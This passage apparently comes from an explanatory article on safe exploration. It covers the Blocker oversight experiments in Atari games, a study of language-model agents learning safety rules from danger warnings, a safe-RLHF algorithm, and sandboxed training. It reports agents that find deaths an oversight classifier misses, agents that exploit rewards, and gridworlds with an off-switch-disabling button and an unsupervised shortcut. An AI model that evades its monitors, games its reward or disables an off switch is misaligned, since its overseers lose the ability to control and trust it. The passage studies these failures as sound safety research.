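Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that received a large penalty for a catastrophe but were not blocked, and these agents kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it continues to train. Even after mastering the game, a blocked agent still attempted the forbidden move about once in 100 episodes. Removing the randomness from its choices didn't help while it was still learning, and the attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off the learning too. Such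 an agent therefore needs the Blocker for as long as it learns, even after it seems to have learned the rule.

The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied and the agent could gain points by dying. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of level 1, where it earned more points than on level 2. Its random exploration was therefore in effect a search for deaths that the Blocker would miss.

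An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The Blocker didn't classify this as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training examples and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 deaths per frame, which is still 100 deaths per million frames.

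In Road Runner, the third condition was not met. The person knew which actions were dangerous, and the agent could have run away from the Coyote, but the Blocker's estimates were not accurate enough.

### The cost of human oversight

The overseer's time depends on three numbers:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one frame, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of frames the person must watch per example. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, the Blocker needed 120 examples, and an example occurred about every 166 frames, so the total was about 4.4 hours.

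The job would have taken longer with a more careful agent. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. Any method that learns about danger from an agent's attempts has the same problem, because a cautious agent provides few examples.

Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, and treated walking off a ledge as a catastrophe. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and they estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to harder games.

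"Trial without Error" suggests several ways to reduce the human work. One is to have the agent seek out catastrophes while a person is there to block them, which lowers $\rho$. Another is to call the person only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar, much as some agents ask a mentor for help. But the program that decides when to call must never overlook a new danger, so it has to be as reliable as the Blocker.

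According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), people who supervise learning robots generally still have to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and choose the correction. In the paper's system, a second learning agent does these jobs, with a person as backup. This could save labour, but the second agent also has to learn what is dangerous.

### Language-model agents with a one-bit warning

A language model has already learned from a large amount of text, so it may need fewer examples. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested this on five of the safety gridworlds, though not the island. The agents could see the grid, the rules for moving and the reward, but nobody told them which actions were unsafe.

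Each experiment had three rounds of three episodes. In each episode, the language model wrote a complete sequence of moves. It then received a list of the steps that had triggered a danger warning, with no explanation of what was wrong or how serious it was. After each round, the model reviewed the results and rewrote a set of rules for itself in plain English. These rules were all it carried into the next round, and its parameters never changed.

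Gallego compared this method with a fixed prompt and with a method that reviewed only the reward. The table gives the median performance scores in the final round for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two language models. Each method ran three times.

| Unsafe behaviour | With warnings | Reward only | Fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box into a corner | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Pressing a button that disables an off switch | 42 | 38 | 38 |
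| Crossing a forbidden tile when no supervisor is present | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Going the wrong way round a boat track | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Taking an item that makes later moves random | 44 | 44 | −4 |

With warnings, the median number of unsafe actions in the final round was 0 in all five grids. Results were least reliable in the supervisor grid, where scores ranged from 17 to 41. A fully safe route scores 41.

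The written rules show what the agents had inferred. Under one rule for the box grid, the box was dangerous only when the agent entered its cell from the north, which pushes the box down into the corner. Pushing it sideways is safe. In the off-switch grid, the agent concluded that it should avoid the button but could safely cross the tile that might interrupt it. In the supervisor grid, the agent came to treat the higher reward as a trap.

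Agents didn't learn these distinctions from reward alone. Pushing the box into the corner earned 45 points and the safe detour earned 43, so an agent reviewing only its reward had a reason to prefer the corner. One such agent wrote itself a rule never to move away from the goal's direction, which excluded the detour. In the item grid, however, reward alone was enough, because random moves also reduced it.

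In the boat race, the agent started with a safe route that earned 10 points and, after reviewing its reward, switched to an unsafe one that earned −5. Gallego describes this as an agent exploiting the reward, but the scores only partly support that description. Because the switch also lowered the agent's reward, it looks more like the result of a mistaken theory about the track than a successful exploit.

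The agents learned quickly but still committed violations while exploring. An agent receives a warning only after an unsafe action, so the first warning cannot prevent the violation that triggered it. The method resembles the table of forbidden actions, which is also updated after each violation, but a written rule can cover many similar situations at once.

The warnings were also unusually good, since they came immediately and never missed an unsafe action. When Gallego added false alarms to half of the harmless steps, the average performance score fell by 15%, but in the supervisor grid it fell by 59%. The noise test didn't include missed warnings, which would matter more for safety because the agent could repeat a dangerous action without learning that anything was wrong.

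Gallego repeated the experiment with five written scenarios, including a database migration and a software deployment. Both language models avoided all warnings by the second round. The scenarios used the same safety problems as the grids, so the results show that the method also works when those problems are described in words. They do not show that it can handle a real database with dangers nobody has defined.

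### Too many actions to list

Training a language model by reinforcement learning changes its parameters and usually takes far more than nine episodes. The methods that rule out dangerous actions beforehand are hard to apply here. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token messages, so a shield cannot check each one in advance.

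Harm is also harder to define than a fall from a cliff. Deleting a file may be part of the task or a disaster, depending on the file and what its owner wanted. It is often easier for a program to check whether an agent completed a task than whether it did any damage along the way. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide for practitioners, focuses on training in which a program supplies the reward, for example by running a unit test on code the model has written. Even this kind of training can go wrong. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell.

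### A guarantee for learning from human feedback

Another approach is to have people judge the model's responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on such judgments, usually to make it more helpful while limiting harmful answers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in November 2026, uses small, cautious updates to keep this kind of training within the limits on harm. The algorithm maximises

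$$V_r(\theta)+\eta\sum_i \log\left(V_{g_i}(\theta)-b_i\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $V_r$ is expected helpfulness, $V_{g_i}$ is expected harmlessness on measure $i$, $b_i$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $\eta$ is a small positive weight. As a policy approaches a limit, the term in brackets approaches 0 and its logarithm falls without bound. This pushes the next update away from the limit.

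The algorithm can't observe helpfulness or harmlessness directly, so it estimates them from yes-or-no answers. To determine which change would help, it also runs slightly altered versions of the current policy, and people compare the responses. An altered version could be unsafe even if the current policy is safe, so the paper's high-probability guarantee covers both.

Besides a safe starting policy, the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

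- Small changes to the parameters have a limited effect on the model's behaviour.
- People's answers follow a known statistical relationship to the true helpfulness and harmlessness of the responses.
- Near the limits, some change to the parameters would improve all the nearly violated measures at once.

The limits also apply to averages, so a model that gives one very harmful answer in 10,000 could stay within them.

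The paper tests the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, but trains only eight added parameters. Other models simulated the human judges. In three runs of 300 updates, every policy from the method had an estimated harmlessness above the required minimum, whereas 43.5% of the policies from a multiplier method fell below it. The paper's method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the multiplier method reached 2.94.

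Scaling this up would require many more human judgments. In the theory, the main term in the number of judgments grows with the eighth power of the required accuracy, so halving the permitted error multiplies that term by 256. A second term grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters, so training 80 parameters instead of eight would multiply it by 100,000.

### Training in a sandbox

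The main safeguard during training for language-model agents that run code or browse websites is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the developers can reset. No action available in the sandbox should have irreversible effects outside it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) names sandboxed environments as the way to contain models during research, and adds alignment tests and close monitoring for models already in use within the company.

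An internet connection makes isolation difficult, because an agent can use it to affect other people's systems. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. The decision followed a series of incidents, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). The company's reasons were the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026). The models now use a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). An agent can still learn to search and read pages this way, but it can't change a real website.

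In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argued that every reinforcement learning run for the most advanced models should require structured safety documentation before training continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI, because models become complex in new ways as their abilities grow.

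A sandbox addresses the first condition for zero violations, that the environment must offer a way of acting with no chance of harm. If nothing inside can affect the outside world, every action is safe and there are no dead ends. The agent can delete every file without doing damage, even if it knows nothing about files. But the developers must know every way out. If they overlook a working network connection, the agent could harm real systems, just as an agent could fall off a cliff that its shield's model omits.

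The agent still has to meet the second and third conditions once it leaves the sandbox. It needs to know which actions are harmful, and its estimates have to be accurate, but a sandbox where actions cause no real harm provides no evidence about either. An agent that deletes a test database and still passes its unit test may learn that deletion is acceptable. Developers can add warnings or penalties for such actions, but they first have to decide which actions to cover. The agent must then apply what it learned to real databases, which raises the same difficulty as transferring a robot from a simulator to the real world.
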